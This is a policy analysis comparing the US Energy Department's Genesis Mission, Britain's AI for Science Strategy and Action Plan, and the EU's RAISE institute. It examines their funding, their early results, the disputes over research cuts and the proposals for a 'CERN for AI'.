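The administration's 2027 budget requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum at the DOE, mainly to support three supercomputers at two national laboratories. According to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026), the DOE would have taken the money from hydrogen projects that Congress funded under President Biden.

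Both chambers rejected that request. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported that the Senate's draft instead sets a ceiling of about $467.8 million on Genesis work across three DOE offices. The ceiling would not necessarily add money, and it would limit how much the department could shift from other research. When Wilkinson wrote in late November, Congress had not passed a final budget, and the DOE was running at 2026 funding levels under a temporary law due to expire on December 11. Companies had pledged $2.5 billion, mostly in computing and access to AI models, but Gil told Wilkinson, "We are limited by funding."

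### The dispute over research cuts

Critics of Genesis mostly like the idea of using AI in science, but they object that the administration is promoting it while trying to spend less on research. Its 2027 budget request would cut the NSF, the main federal funder of basic science, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. The DOE's Office of Science, which pays for much of the research behind Genesis, would lose 13%, and its division for biological and environmental research would lose 54%. Even computing research within that office would shrink. Kratsios told the House committee that federal research funding would fall overall in 2027.

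Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff of the White House science office under Biden, told Liu that the $293 million call was "a good thing to do" but that he worried about the cuts around it. He argued that the next advances in AI might come from biologists, mathematicians or cognitive scientists, many of whom depend on the NSF. An NSF representative replied that the NSF's work and the DOE's were complementary and that the two agencies were coordinating. Their roles are complementary, but that does not make up for a $4.8 billion cut. The $5 billion in Genesis commitments cannot make up for it either, because part of that money comes from the NSF.

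Congress, however, has so far resisted the cuts the president requested. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief* shows that the administration wanted to reduce the Office of Science's budget from $8.24 billion to $7.09 billion for 2026. The office kept around $8 billion, and the NSF's budget stayed at about $8.8 billion. Critics have a stronger case about money that Congress approved but researchers have not received. Members of the House committee asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants. He said he was not aware of the details and that the agency had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds.

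Kratsios gave a fuller answer about a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which research to fund. He said that too few proposals now aim for groundbreaking ideas, and that NSF awards would still depend on merit. Reviewers may well favour safe projects, as many scientists worry. But political appointees would not obviously be better at recognising a promising idea, and his argument does not explain why grants were late.

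#### Did Genesis take money from other research?

Two articles from Granted AI, a company that offers help with grant applications, accuse the DOE of diverting research funds to Genesis within its own budget. Almeida (2026) claimed that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their program budgets would fall by about a third. Almeida wrote that Congress had held funding fairly steady, but the DOE was moving money from traditional grants to the mission. *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* argued that the $293 million call displaced other work because it drew on the existing Office of Science budget.

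A company blog is weak evidence for what happened inside a government department, but better sources support part of its account. Stephenson's slides confirm that the call used existing funds, and IFP concluded that most Genesis money came from the DOE's regular budget or from laboratories' discretionary funds. Neither source confirms the cut of a third that the blog reported. The slides list about $210 million for nuclear physics research in 2026, out of a total of $866 million, but do not show how much of the research money went to Genesis. For 2027 the administration requested $62.1 million less for that research, a cut of roughly 30%, which Congress could still refuse.

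Gil has disputed the reports of diversion, as Zhang noted at the mission's first anniversary. Some evidence supports him. Universities lead most of the first 278 projects, and two of the original challenges are in particle and nuclear physics, so some of the money returns to the fields that reportedly lost it. The DOE also continues to fund researchers through other competitions. On the day of the October awards, it announced $96 million for early-career scientists, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026).

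Much of the disagreement is over the word "diverting". If the budget is fixed, the DOE cannot spend the money it puts into Genesis on ordinary grants. A physicist who wins a Genesis award to train a model on accelerator data may see this as a change of method, while a colleague whose work does not suit AI will see it as a cut. Gil accepts that such work exists, and told staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory that some problems lack suitable data and others need AI methods that nobody has invented yet. The DOE could settle the matter by publishing what each field received before and after the mission began, with Genesis awards listed separately.

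More broadly, Gil argues that Congress should provide more money for science as well as for Genesis. He told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the mission needed both larger research budgets and a law to make it permanent. His position is consistent, and the extra money would resolve the conflict, but his own administration has asked Congress for less in its budget request.

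### Results so far

In February 2026 Gil told FedScoop that the Department of Energy would "show quite a lot of results this year". By the mission's anniversary in November, the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) listed as the main milestones 297 projects at 369 institutions, the companies' contributions and a new supercomputer, Lux, which the department brought online at Oak Ridge in less than a year. These milestones are real achievements in organisation and engineering, but they are not yet scientific findings.

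Measured scientific results are much harder to find. The most concrete early example is a foundation model for nuclear and particle physics at Brookhaven, whose developers used 300 petabytes of data from a particle collider. They told Gil that the model followed a scaling law, improving predictably with more data and larger size, which suggests that further investment would produce a better model. This result is not a discovery about particles. The team also presented it only ten weeks after Trump signed the order, so most of the work had probably begun before then.

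Other figures are forecasts. GridFM 2.0, a project led by Brookhaven, is supposed to simulate up to a billion situations on the electricity grid in 24 hours. Grid operators will care more about whether it prevents blackouts or lowers bills than about how many situations it simulates.

It is too early to treat the lack of discoveries as evidence of failure, because the DOE selected its first outside projects only in July, and even the short ones last nine months. Phase I teams must apply for larger awards by December 17, 2026, according to NJIT's *The Genesis Mission*, a university notice about the call. That is less than five months after the first selections, so reviewers will have to judge most of the projects before they are finished.

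### How to test a doubling of productivity

To reach the DOE's goal, research productivity would have to rise by about 7.2% a year for ten years. But officials have described the goal in different ways. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) quotes Gil applying it to the country's entire "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", which includes research by private companies. The White House wrote in July of doubling "R&D output". Productivity is output divided by its cost, so productivity can rise when output doesn't. If research spending fell by 13% and scientists discovered as much as before, productivity would rise by 15%.

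In December 2025, Gil listed some possible measures for lawmakers: computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, how well AI models solve problems, and whether scientists use them. All four would help a manager judge whether the platform was working, but they would not show whether the country was getting more science for its money. Counting publications would not help much either, because AI makes it easier to write papers that add little.

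He also told them that AI models could be 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. Speeding up a particular calculation that much can still have little effect on a whole project. If calculations take up a fifth of a project's time, and experiments, analysis and approvals the rest, making the calculations a thousand times faster would speed up the project by only about 25%. To double the project's pace, AI would have to cut its total time in half, which is why automated experiments and faster licensing are so important to the plan.

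National statistics would be a poor test of the mission even with an agreed definition, because the March call amounts to about 0.03% of a trillion dollars and private companies are adopting AI in research whether or not the DOE helps them. Testing the mission one challenge at a time would be easier. The DOE could record how long it now takes to license a reactor or develop a material, then time similar work done with the platform, counting the failures and the cost of computing.

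Because Genesis drew so many applicants, researchers could also separate its effect from the general progress of AI by comparing teams that narrowly won an award with teams that narrowly missed one. The two groups should have been about equally promising at the start. After several years, independent experts who did not know which teams had won could judge what each had found. This would require the DOE to keep its reviewers' scores and follow the unsuccessful teams as well as the winners.

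## How much of the UK's AI policy rests on science?

Two documents set out most of Britain's case for AI, and they rely on science to very different degrees. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 covers the whole economy and justifies AI mainly by economic growth and better public services. The *AI for Science Strategy*, published ten months later, gives scientific discovery as its main reason for supporting AI.

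### The Action Plan's case for AI

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, commissioned the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) from Matt Clifford, a technology investor. None of its 50 recommendations is chiefly about AI for science. They fall into three groups: computing power, data, skills and regulation; the use of AI by public services and businesses; and support for British companies at the frontier.

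Science comes up in a few places. Clifford names AI for science, along with robotics, as an emerging British strength that could transform the economy. He wants the country's long-term computing plan to support AI for science, and he suggests a new investment unit, UK Sovereign AI, could back companies in the field.

His main example is AlphaFold, which he credits with saving an estimated 400 million years of researcher time. That is about two years for each of the roughly 200 million structures in its database. Biologists would never have spent two years on most of those structures, so the estimate is a better measure of AlphaFold's output than of the time it saved.

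The argument relies much more on economic claims than on scientific ones. Clifford writes that wider use of AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, a figure he takes from a report on Google's impact in Britain. His examples include software that helps teachers plan lessons and tools that help doctors read chest X-rays.

Science is therefore a minor supporting reason in the Action Plan. Removing the passages about science would not change the recommendations on public services and business. The cases for public supercomputers and for Sovereign AI would each lose an argument, but both would still rest on growth and national security.

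### The asymmetric bet

Clifford admits that nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years. He still argues for heavy investment as an "asymmetric bet", in which investing too little is much riskier than investing too much. If progress slows, Britain would still gain from using today's models, better infrastructure and more skilled people. If progress continues, a country home to advanced AI could help to shape the future of science, technology and work, while other countries would have to accept its decisions.

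This argument is persuasive for modest sums, since skills and good data keep much of their value even if AI delivers less than hoped. But Clifford does not estimate the possible gain, the chance of achieving it or the total cost, so readers cannot judge whether the expected gain justifies the spending. The same reasoning would support £2 billion or £20 billion. He also does not compare AI with other uses of the money, although he acknowledges that public finances are tight.

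Overinvesting has real costs, and computer chips are an example. The plan assumes in a footnote that by 2030 a pound spent on AI processors will buy eight times as much computing power. Clifford uses this to reassure the Treasury about his proposal to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR), Britain's network of public AI supercomputers, at least twentyfold by 2030. At 2030 prices, twenty times the capacity would cost only two and a half times as much. But the same trend means that a government that buys too early gets less computing power for its money.

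It is also unclear how large a stake in advanced AI the money would buy. Clifford expects the computing power behind frontier models to grow about 10,000-fold between 2024 and 2029, as it did in the previous five years. A twentyfold increase in public computing power could help university researchers a great deal, but it would leave public computers far behind the frontier. The UK would have to get most of its stake through private companies, and the best-known one in London, Google DeepMind, has an American owner.

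The bet weighs the risk of wasting money against the risk of missing out. It treats rapid progress only as the outcome in which the investment pays off, and leaves out the possibility that AI keeps advancing and does serious harm. Clifford addresses harm elsewhere in the plan, where he recommends continuing to support AISI and quickly clarifying the rules for frontier models, which ministers have since delayed.

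Clifford could reply that other countries will build frontier AI however much Britain spends, so British investment adds little danger and brings some influence over safety. That is a reasonable defence of buying computers. But he warns against "underpreparing" as well as underinvesting, and a country that expects rapid progress has as much reason to prepare for accidents and attacks as for growth.

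### What the AI for Science Strategy contains

The UK government's science strategy has two objectives. The first is to build up AI-driven science in Britain, including autonomous laboratories and general-purpose AI tools for researchers. The second is to keep the country among the world's scientific leaders as AI changes how researchers work. The strategy groups its actions towards the second objective under three pillars: data, compute, and people and culture.

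Ministers chose five priority fields: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies. They based the choice on existing British strengths, the government's industrial strategy and the opportunities for AI.

The government prefers creating new datasets to cleaning up old ones, because researchers can design new data around a particular problem. It makes exceptions for records that nobody could collect again, such as a health survey that has followed the same people for decades. It also aims, within five years, to start training at least 1,000 doctoral researchers who can combine AI with another science.

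Sovereign AI will run the open call for autonomous laboratories. Officials expect these laboratories to run experiments faster and produce better data, because a robot can record every step in the same format.

#### The drug mission

The strategy also introduces "missions", which are ambitious goals with a deadline. The first is that by 2030, getting a drug ready for clinical trials should take no more than 100 days. This stage normally takes years. Researchers have to identify a target in the body, usually a protein involved in the disease. They then look for a molecule that binds to it, and adjust the molecule until the body can absorb it safely.

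The government hopes to use AI at each step. AI agents would search scientific papers and genetic data for promising targets. The government has put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium that is measuring how drugs attach to proteins, so that models can learn from more data and predict binding better. A £30 million research hub would develop better ways to test drugs before they reach patients, and regulators would learn how to assess evidence from AI models.

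This goal is easier to check than most of the Genesis challenges, but ministers did not explain when the 100 days begin or how many drugs would be needed to meet it. If they begin only once scientists have identified a drug target, the goal leaves out one of the hardest parts of developing a drug. One success against a well-studied disease would also be a much smaller achievement than a method that works routinely.

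The strategy notes that an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 was available in 63 days because scientists had already developed the technology for other diseases. That earlier work may have mattered more than how fast they worked afterwards.

#### Time on public supercomputers

The strategy offers researchers three levels of access to the AIRR. The last column of the table shows how many processors would have to run day and night to use up each award.

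| Type of access | Maximum award | Equivalent in processors |
|---|---|---|
| Small projects and new users | 10,000 processor-hours over three months | About 5 |
| Large projects in the five fields | 200,000 to 1 million processor-hours over six months | About 45 to 230 |
| "System takeover" for a mission | 1.4 million processor-hours over two weeks | About 4,200 |

An Oxford team used 10,000 hours for research on cancer vaccines, so even a small award can be useful. A takeover provides only 40% more hours than the largest six-month award, but it concentrates them in a fortnight. That suits a team that wants to train one large model in a single run, while the six-month award is better for a team that needs to try many ideas and learn from its mistakes.

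#### Discovery as a route to growth

Ministers presented even this strategy as economic policy. The day after its publication, the AI minister wrote to the House of Lords science committee, describing the government's latest steps on AI in terms of growth, investment and jobs (Narayan, 2025, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*). Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, told MPs that her first priority was to use science and technology to grow the economy (UK Parliament transcript). Discovery is still the strategy's main rationale, but the government seems to want discoveries largely for economic reasons.

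### How much of the money is for science?

Ministers promised the strategy up to £137 million, which is at most about 7% of the £2 billion for the Action Plan between 2026 and 2030. The share of AI spending that helps science is probably higher, because researchers also benefit from supercomputers that the government pays for separately.

How much higher science's share is depends partly on what the £2 billion is for. The science strategy describes it as money to deliver the Action Plan in general. In his foreword to *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said £2 billion was for expanding computing capacity twentyfold. If he meant the same £2 billion, and most of it buys computers, science's share depends mainly on who gets to use them.

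A second large figure comes from UKRI (UK Research and Innovation), the government's main research funding agency. Its first AI strategy, published in February 2026, commits £1.6 billion to AI over four years. Adding this to the £2 billion would count some money twice. UKRI's strategy covers three sums that the government had already announced:

- up to £137 million for the AI for Science Strategy;
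- up to £250 million for cloud computing through the AIRR;
- £36 million to upgrade a supercomputer in Cambridge.

Together they come to £423 million, about a quarter of the £1.6 billion if all three count towards it. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* says that UKRI's total includes work on DSIT's behalf and that the amounts could change.

Most of UKRI's AI money also has other purposes. Transforming research through AI is one of its six priorities, alongside developing AI technology itself, training people, helping businesses, promoting responsible AI and building infrastructure. For example, UKRI decided in June 2026 to set up two AI research laboratories with up to £60 million, instead of the one £40 million laboratory it first planned.

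These sums are small compared with British research funding as a whole. According to Kendall's (2025) letter to the House of Commons science committee, UKRI's total settlement is £38.6 billion, and more than £14 billion of it will support curiosity-driven research. AI accounts for about 4% of the settlement and the science strategy for less than 0.4%. Even if all the money for the science strategy came out of other grants, the average loss would be slight, although a particular field could lose much more. In the United States, by contrast, Genesis coincides with attempts to cut science funding.

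### What has the government delivered?

By its own count, the government had met 38 of the Action Plan's 50 actions by January 2026. The count measures commitments more than results. Ministers had designated five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning and power, but DSIT still listed delivering the zones as work to do. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened in July 2025, is a more solid achievement. So is the use of AI on 2.4 million chest X-rays, about a third of the health service's total. Starmer grouped the year's achievements under skills, public services and the economy, with no heading for science.

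Progress on the science strategy is harder to measure. The Henry Royce Institute's *Government launches AI for Science Strategy* reported that DSIT had opened the promised competition for computing time, and British universities published a joint statement in support. The energy department paid for Sunrise, a supercomputer for fusion research that the UK government planned to switch on in June 2026.

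In July, ARIA (2026), the public agency for high-risk research, announced a second group of fellows who will bring AI expertise into scientific laboratories. The first group had produced more than 50 papers, 25 open-source tools and two companies. But the fellowship was already running when the strategy appeared, so it is weak evidence of what the strategy has achieved.

The clearest shortfall is in the missions. Ministers promised to launch "a handful" more in 2026, but the year is almost over and there is no sign of a second mission.

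In December 2025, Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Kendall how anyone would know whether the spending had worked. Kendall replied that the benefits of research are often indirect and can take decades to appear. She said her department would track measures such as patents, publications, private investment and jobs, and estimated that each pound of public research spending eventually brings £8 in net benefits.

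Her point about delay is fair, but the £8 is an average across all civil research. It can't be used to test the strategy's main premise, that a pound spent on AI for science achieves more than a pound spent on an ordinary grant. The planned national survey of how researchers use AI should help a little by showing which fields have adopted the tools. As with Genesis, measuring the benefit would also require comparing similar teams with and without the extra support.

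### Who is responsible for AI in science now?

On July 21, 2026, the day after Andy Burnham became prime minister, the government announced that it would break up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) explained that technology and innovation are not separate parts of the economy, so DSIT's work should move to the departments where it could have the most direct effect. The announcement did not mention AI for science, which now falls under several departments.

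| Area | Responsible body after the break-up |
|---|---|
| AI strategy and AISI | Cabinet Office |
| Science and innovation | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Sovereign AI, including its call for autonomous laboratories | Apparently the Cabinet Office |
| The fusion supercomputer | The energy department, as before |
| The AI for Science Strategy as a whole | Not specified in the announcement |

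The entry for Sovereign AI is inferred from the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026), a November press release about an investment in a company that designs medicines with AI.

The Tony Blair Institute had thought that, because DSIT was in charge of both AI and research, each policy could strengthen the other. The department's break-up removed that advantage. DSIT was also meant to lead many of the science strategy's actions jointly with UKRI, so someone else now has to take over its role.

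Patrick Vallance, who signed the science strategy as science minister, left that post in July. Within days he returned as chair of the prime minister's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). His appointment provides some continuity, but the official description of the taskforce's purpose refers to growth, prosperity and public services, and does not mention research.

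Parliament objected quickly. A member of the House of Lords used an urgent question to press ministers on funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, 2026). Onwurah warned that the departments inheriting DSIT's work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention (Civil Service World, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026). Later that week, she complained that ministers still had not confirmed where DSIT's teams would go (Civil Service World, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026).

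Scientists disagreed about the change, and Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, summarised the debate. Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, said that science must not become a secondary concern in a business department, and universities feared that short-term needs would take money from long-term research. The Russell Group of leading universities and Greg Clark, a former science minister, supported the merger. Some supporters thought that DSIT had paid too much attention to AI and too little to the research that industry needs. In Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026), a former ministerial adviser saw the closure as a sign that Burnham wanted a "fresh start" on science funding.

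The supporters have a point about industry, since a new drug or material is of little use until a company can make it. But the critics are probably right about the short term, because officials who are changing departments have less time for a strategy with a 2030 deadline.

The new government justified its first big AI package, in October 2026, less by scientific discovery than by security, jobs and British-owned technology. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity, an extra £60 million for Sovereign AI, and more money for AISI and cyber defence. The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, almost three-quarters as much as the entire science strategy could receive. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more, mostly in computing and access to their models.

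The AI Biosecurity Lab will use frontier AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, so its work overlaps with the drug mission. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) praises AI's potential for scientific discovery and warns in the same paragraph that more capable systems create new biological risks. Science is a supporting reason for the lab, because the government would still want to detect outbreaks if AI discovered no new drugs. The lab will be an independent non-profit, so one more body will share responsibility for AI in British science.

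## What is the EU's RAISE, and what became of the idea of a CERN for AI?

RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is a research institute that links existing research groups and offers them grants, data, training and time on public computers. It has no laboratory of its own. The European Commission, the EU's executive, launched it as a pilot on November 3, 2025. More than a year earlier, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to pool Europe's AI resources on the model of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The most ambitious supporters of a "CERN for AI" had wanted something much larger with a different purpose: a public laboratory to build general-purpose AI that Europeans could trust.

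### Who wanted a CERN for AI?

European governments founded CERN after the Second World War, when most particle physics research happened in the United States. CLAIRE, a confederation of AI laboratories, and euRobotics, an association of robotics researchers and companies, proposed a similar effort for AI in *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They wanted Europe to have "trustworthy European alternatives" to systems like ChatGPT by the end of the decade. A central site would offer computing power, carefully selected data and testing facilities, and researchers would work there for a fixed time before taking their expertise home. The associations put the public cost at about €100 billion over six years, or twelve times CERN's annual budget for each of those years.

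By "trustworthy" they meant systems that satisfied seven criteria the EU had already defined. They thought existing systems failed these criteria, and that this would matter most once AI controlled robots. They also considered "badly made or malevolent AI" too serious a problem to leave to companies. Safe AI was therefore a main purpose of the proposal, along with independence from foreign technology firms.

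The distributed institute that the EU's scientific advisers recommended in 2024 had the narrower aim of improving science, though they expected it to follow European values such as fairness and transparency. Andrea Renda of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, then tried to combine the advisers' institute, CLAIRE's moonshot and a fund for public digital infrastructure into a single project.

Von der Leyen took up the idea in July 2024, in the political guidelines for her second term. She proposed a "European AI Research Council" that would pool resources as CERN does, but gave no budget, site or research program. The proposal came in a passage about productivity. A few lines earlier, she wrote that Europe was already leading on safer AI and must now focus on "becoming a global leader in AI innovation". Her proposal did not include the aim of building safer AI. The advisers' chair, Nicole Grobert,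 still told European Interest that it was great to see the proposal gaining traction.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank formerly called the International Centre for Future Generations, objected that earlier proposals focused too narrowly on AI in science and academia. Its researchers Pataki, Reddel and colleagues called for one concentrated effort to develop "world-class, trustworthy AI models". CFG put the cost at €30 billion or more. In a later blueprint, it suggested a joint undertaking, a legal form the EU already uses for shared research bodies. Member countries would have ultimate control, and tiers of membership would protect sensitive technology.

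Like CLAIRE, the think tank CFG made trustworthy AI a main purpose, but it went further by asking who should control the laboratory. CFG also promised Europe a multi-trillion-euro share of the AI market. Neither organisation's case depended on scientific discovery.

### What survived

In February 2025, von der Leyen described AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training advanced models, as a partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" (European Commission, 2025). By October the label had moved to RAISE, which EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) called a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'". The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), which set out the plan for RAISE on October 8, does not use the phrase.

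The Commission in effect split the idea of a CERN for AI in two, assigning the hardware to the gigafactories and the research community to RAISE. It did not ask a public laboratory to build a trustworthy rival to ChatGPT.

| | CLAIRE and euRobotics, 2023 | RAISE, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | AI tools for scientists, and some basic research on AI |
| Place | A central site with a network around it | Existing laboratories |
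| Computers | Its own | Priority on machines that others run |
| Public money | About €100 billion over six years | €107 million for the pilot, and up to €600 million for access to gigafactories |

The pilot's €107 million covers two years of calls. That is about €54 million a year, or roughly 4% of CERN's own annual budget.

### How the institute works

RAISE has two pillars. "AI in science" helps researchers in other fields use AI, while "Science for AI" pays for research on AI itself. The European Commission expects each to benefit the other, because hard scientific problems lead AI researchers to invent new methods that scientists can then use.

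Networks of laboratories do the work in both pillars. A Thematic Network of Excellence brings together groups that apply AI to one field, and a European Network of Frontier AI Labs would bring together groups that do AI research. According to *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science (RAISE pilot) (RIA)*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, at least half the members of a thematic network must already have developed new AI tools for science. This requirement should keep out groups that have only added AI to an old proposal.

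The Commission uses materials science as its example. Laboratories would share their data and results in common formats and combine foundation models with automated experiments, much as the Genesis Mission plans to. Start-ups would then turn the best new materials into products such as batteries or solar cells. The DOE owns many of the laboratories and computers behind Genesis, but RAISE needs independent institutions in many countries to agree to work together.

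The networks will get their computing power from AI Factories, which are centres built around the EU's public supercomputers, and later from the gigafactories. A new access rule lets selected EU-funded projects go ahead of other requests without a second scientific review. This helps because a team that has won a grant can otherwise wait months for the machine it needs, or fail to get it. The Commission also plans "Data Labs" inside the AI Factories to clean and combine datasets, and RAISE is supposed to identify which important data are missing.

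Money is the hardest resource to pool. About 90% of public research funding in the EU comes from national governments, so the Commission can coordinate most of it only if they agree. The strategy suggests that governments "could seek to align" their plans for AI in science, but does not commit them to doing so.

### The call for research on AI itself

The second pillar has a single grant of €17 million, about a sixth of the pilot. Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*, a page from a network that advises applicants for EU digital research funding, reproduces the call. The winning consortium has to:

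- connect leading AI research institutes so that they work as one distributed "European AI Institute";
- write a research agenda for the next five years of AI, with targets and milestones;
- carry out joint research and supervise doctoral students and postdocs together;
- invite further laboratories and experts to take part during the first year.

The call does not mention AI safety. The consortium writes its own agenda, so it could still study safety, but the Commission neither requires such research nor reserves money for it. This is weaker than the commitment in the October strategy, where the Commission promised basic research that would address AI's limitations and ensure "robust, safe and trustworthy AI development".

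Elsewhere in RAISE, "trustworthy" mostly refers to good research practice. RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* describes a working group that covers transparency, reproducible results, ethics, data protection and intellectual property. The group is looking for principles that scientists can follow when they use AI from any source, whereas CLAIRE and CFG wanted a new laboratory to produce trustworthy AI.

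Only four consortia applied to the call, and the evaluators ruled out two as inadmissible or ineligible. They chose one of the remaining two and put the other on a reserve list. The funding threshold was 12.5 points out of 15, lower than for nine of the other eleven topics in the same round. The limited competition was partly predictable, because the Commission wanted one large group of elite institutes, which few people can assemble. As of late November 2026, Ideal-ist had not named the winner and estimated that the grant agreement would follow by mid-December.

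### How much of the money is new?

The European Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025) lists €107 million for the pilot, €75 million for networks and doctoral training, and €600 million for access to gigafactories. The individual calls show that the €75 million is part of the €107 million. Three of the sums below come from Science|Business (2025), a news service on research policy, and the €17 million comes from Ideal-ist.

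| Call | Sum |
|---|---|
| Thematic networks in materials, agriculture and environmental science | €28 million |
| Doctoral networks | €30 million |
| Network of AI laboratories ("Science for AI") | €17 million |
| **Subtotal: networks and training** | **€75 million** |
| Laboratory automation | €32 million |
| **Total** | **€107 million** |

Of the €75 million, €30 million therefore pays for doctoral training in the strict sense, and the rest pays for research networks. Science|Business also mentioned €30 million for foundation models in fields such as materials and climate science, and €3 million for a secretariat. Judging by the sums, both appear to be in addition to the €107 million.

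All of the money comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's €93.5 billion research program, which ends in 2027. The Commission reserved part of an existing budget, as the DOE did for Genesis. The pilot is small compared with what the EU was already spending. Horizon Europe's 2025 plan included about €1.6 billion for AI, including about €700 million for AI in science. The Commission had also organised research this way before, giving more than €100 million to nine other networks of AI laboratories.

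The new elements are mostly organisational: a common name, funding calls that span fields the program usually separates, a secretariat, and faster access to computers. These could be worth having if they cost little. A good coordinator could save more than the secretariat costs by preventing two teams in different countries from building the same dataset.

The €600 million is more than five times the size of the pilot, but it will go to the gigafactories in return for computing time. Scientists will share that time with start-ups, and the Commission has not published how much each group will get.

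The Commission's larger promises are for later. It wants to double Horizon Europe's annual AI investment to over €3 billion by 2028, and to double the part for AI in science to about €1.4 billion. It also plans to expand RAISE under the EU's 2028–2034 budget and start a "moonshot" on types of AI beyond today's large language models. The strategy promises RAISE "significant and dedicated" support from that budget but gives no figure, and the member states are still arguing about the budget as a whole.

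### Too small, too slow, too rigid?

Scientists and university leaders at the launch in Copenhagen mostly welcomed the idea, according to Science|Business, but many had doubts about the plan. Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI companies and co-writes an annual report on AI, attended three sessions on RAISE and said he still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms". He thought EU investments in AI were usually 10 to 100 times too small. As an investor, he has an interest in larger sums, but the heads of two university associations, who supported RAISE, also asked for more money.

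Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association made a more basic criticism, calling RAISE "a process rather than a structure" that could be "anything to anybody". He agreed that Europe needed better coordination. But some fields lack data, while others lack computers or people, and an institute that offers a little of everything may not solve the main problem in any of them.

The head of a Danish digital research centre wished the money had been available the next day. Science|Business warned that projects might not begin until 2028 or 2029, because most calls belonged to the 2026–27 work program. That forecast now looks too pessimistic for the first grants. If the consortium for the second pillar signs its agreement this month, it could start work in early 2027, a little over a year after the launch. The DOE moved faster, choosing its first outside projects about four months after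 its main Genesis call.

Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, worried about rigid plans. Some projects running in 2025 had set their goals before ChatGPT existed, and researchers had little freedom to change them. This is a serious problem in AI because a method can become outdated during a three-year grant.

The Commission answered some of these criticisms better than others:

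- On flexibility, research commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva accepted the point and said she wanted to let scientists change direction during a project.
- On structure, Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, said that RAISE was meant to connect existing scientists, not to create a new physical institute.
- On scale, officials pointed to the next budget. Liviu Stirbat, who heads the AI in science unit, said the aim was to lead the next generation of AI, not to "chase the train now".

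Stirbat's answer makes sense for basic research, since €107 million would not buy Europe a place among today's leading AI companies. It is less helpful to a biologist who needs good tools this year.

Russo also said that the United States and China were strong on AI but had no strategy or dedicated actions for AI in science. But four weeks earlier, the Commission's own strategy had listed both countries among those with national initiatives in the field. Trump signed the Genesis order three weeks after Russo spoke.

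### The pilot a year later

By late 2026 RAISE had a coordinating team, a website and some corporate partners, but little research of its own. The coordinating team is SCIANCE, a project that began in January with 13 organisations, including the European Science Foundation and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. OpenAIRE's *SCIANCE project kicks off* (2026) lists its main tasks as a research agenda for AI in science, a plan for upgrading infrastructure, and a trial version of the RAISE secretariat. The project covers five areas: physics and astronomy, materials, life sciences, earth sciences, and the social sciences and humanities.

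Other parts are behind schedule. The Commission had planned to set up an academic advisory board by the end of 2025, but in June 2026 it was still looking for members, with applications open until September 4, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). The delay may matter little for the pilot, but the board is supposed to help steer RAISE, and the Commission had by then already written and closed some of the main calls.

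At a second summit, in Dublin on October 15, the Commission opened the RAISE Hub, a website for resources and contacts, along with a discussion forum and an observatory. One entry in the Hub's registry of good practices describes a service that lets researchers in any field run AI image-analysis models without powerful computers of their own. *Cross-disciplinary reuse of BioImage.IO AI models in Galaxy* (Chiang Jurado, 2026), an article about that entry, describes RAISE as still "strongly focused" on learning what researchers need. Asking researchers is sensible and partly addresses Jørgensen's criticism, but the Commission had chosen the topics of its first grants before it received most of their answers.

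The Dublin summit also brought the first private pledges. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists pledges from Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind, Sanofi, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and two scientific publishers. Contributors can offer money, computing capacity, AI models, data or training, and the Commission will review progress each year. Mistral, a French AI company, will work with CERN on what they describe as the largest foundation model in physics. CERN is now a partner in one RAISE project rather than the template for the whole institute.

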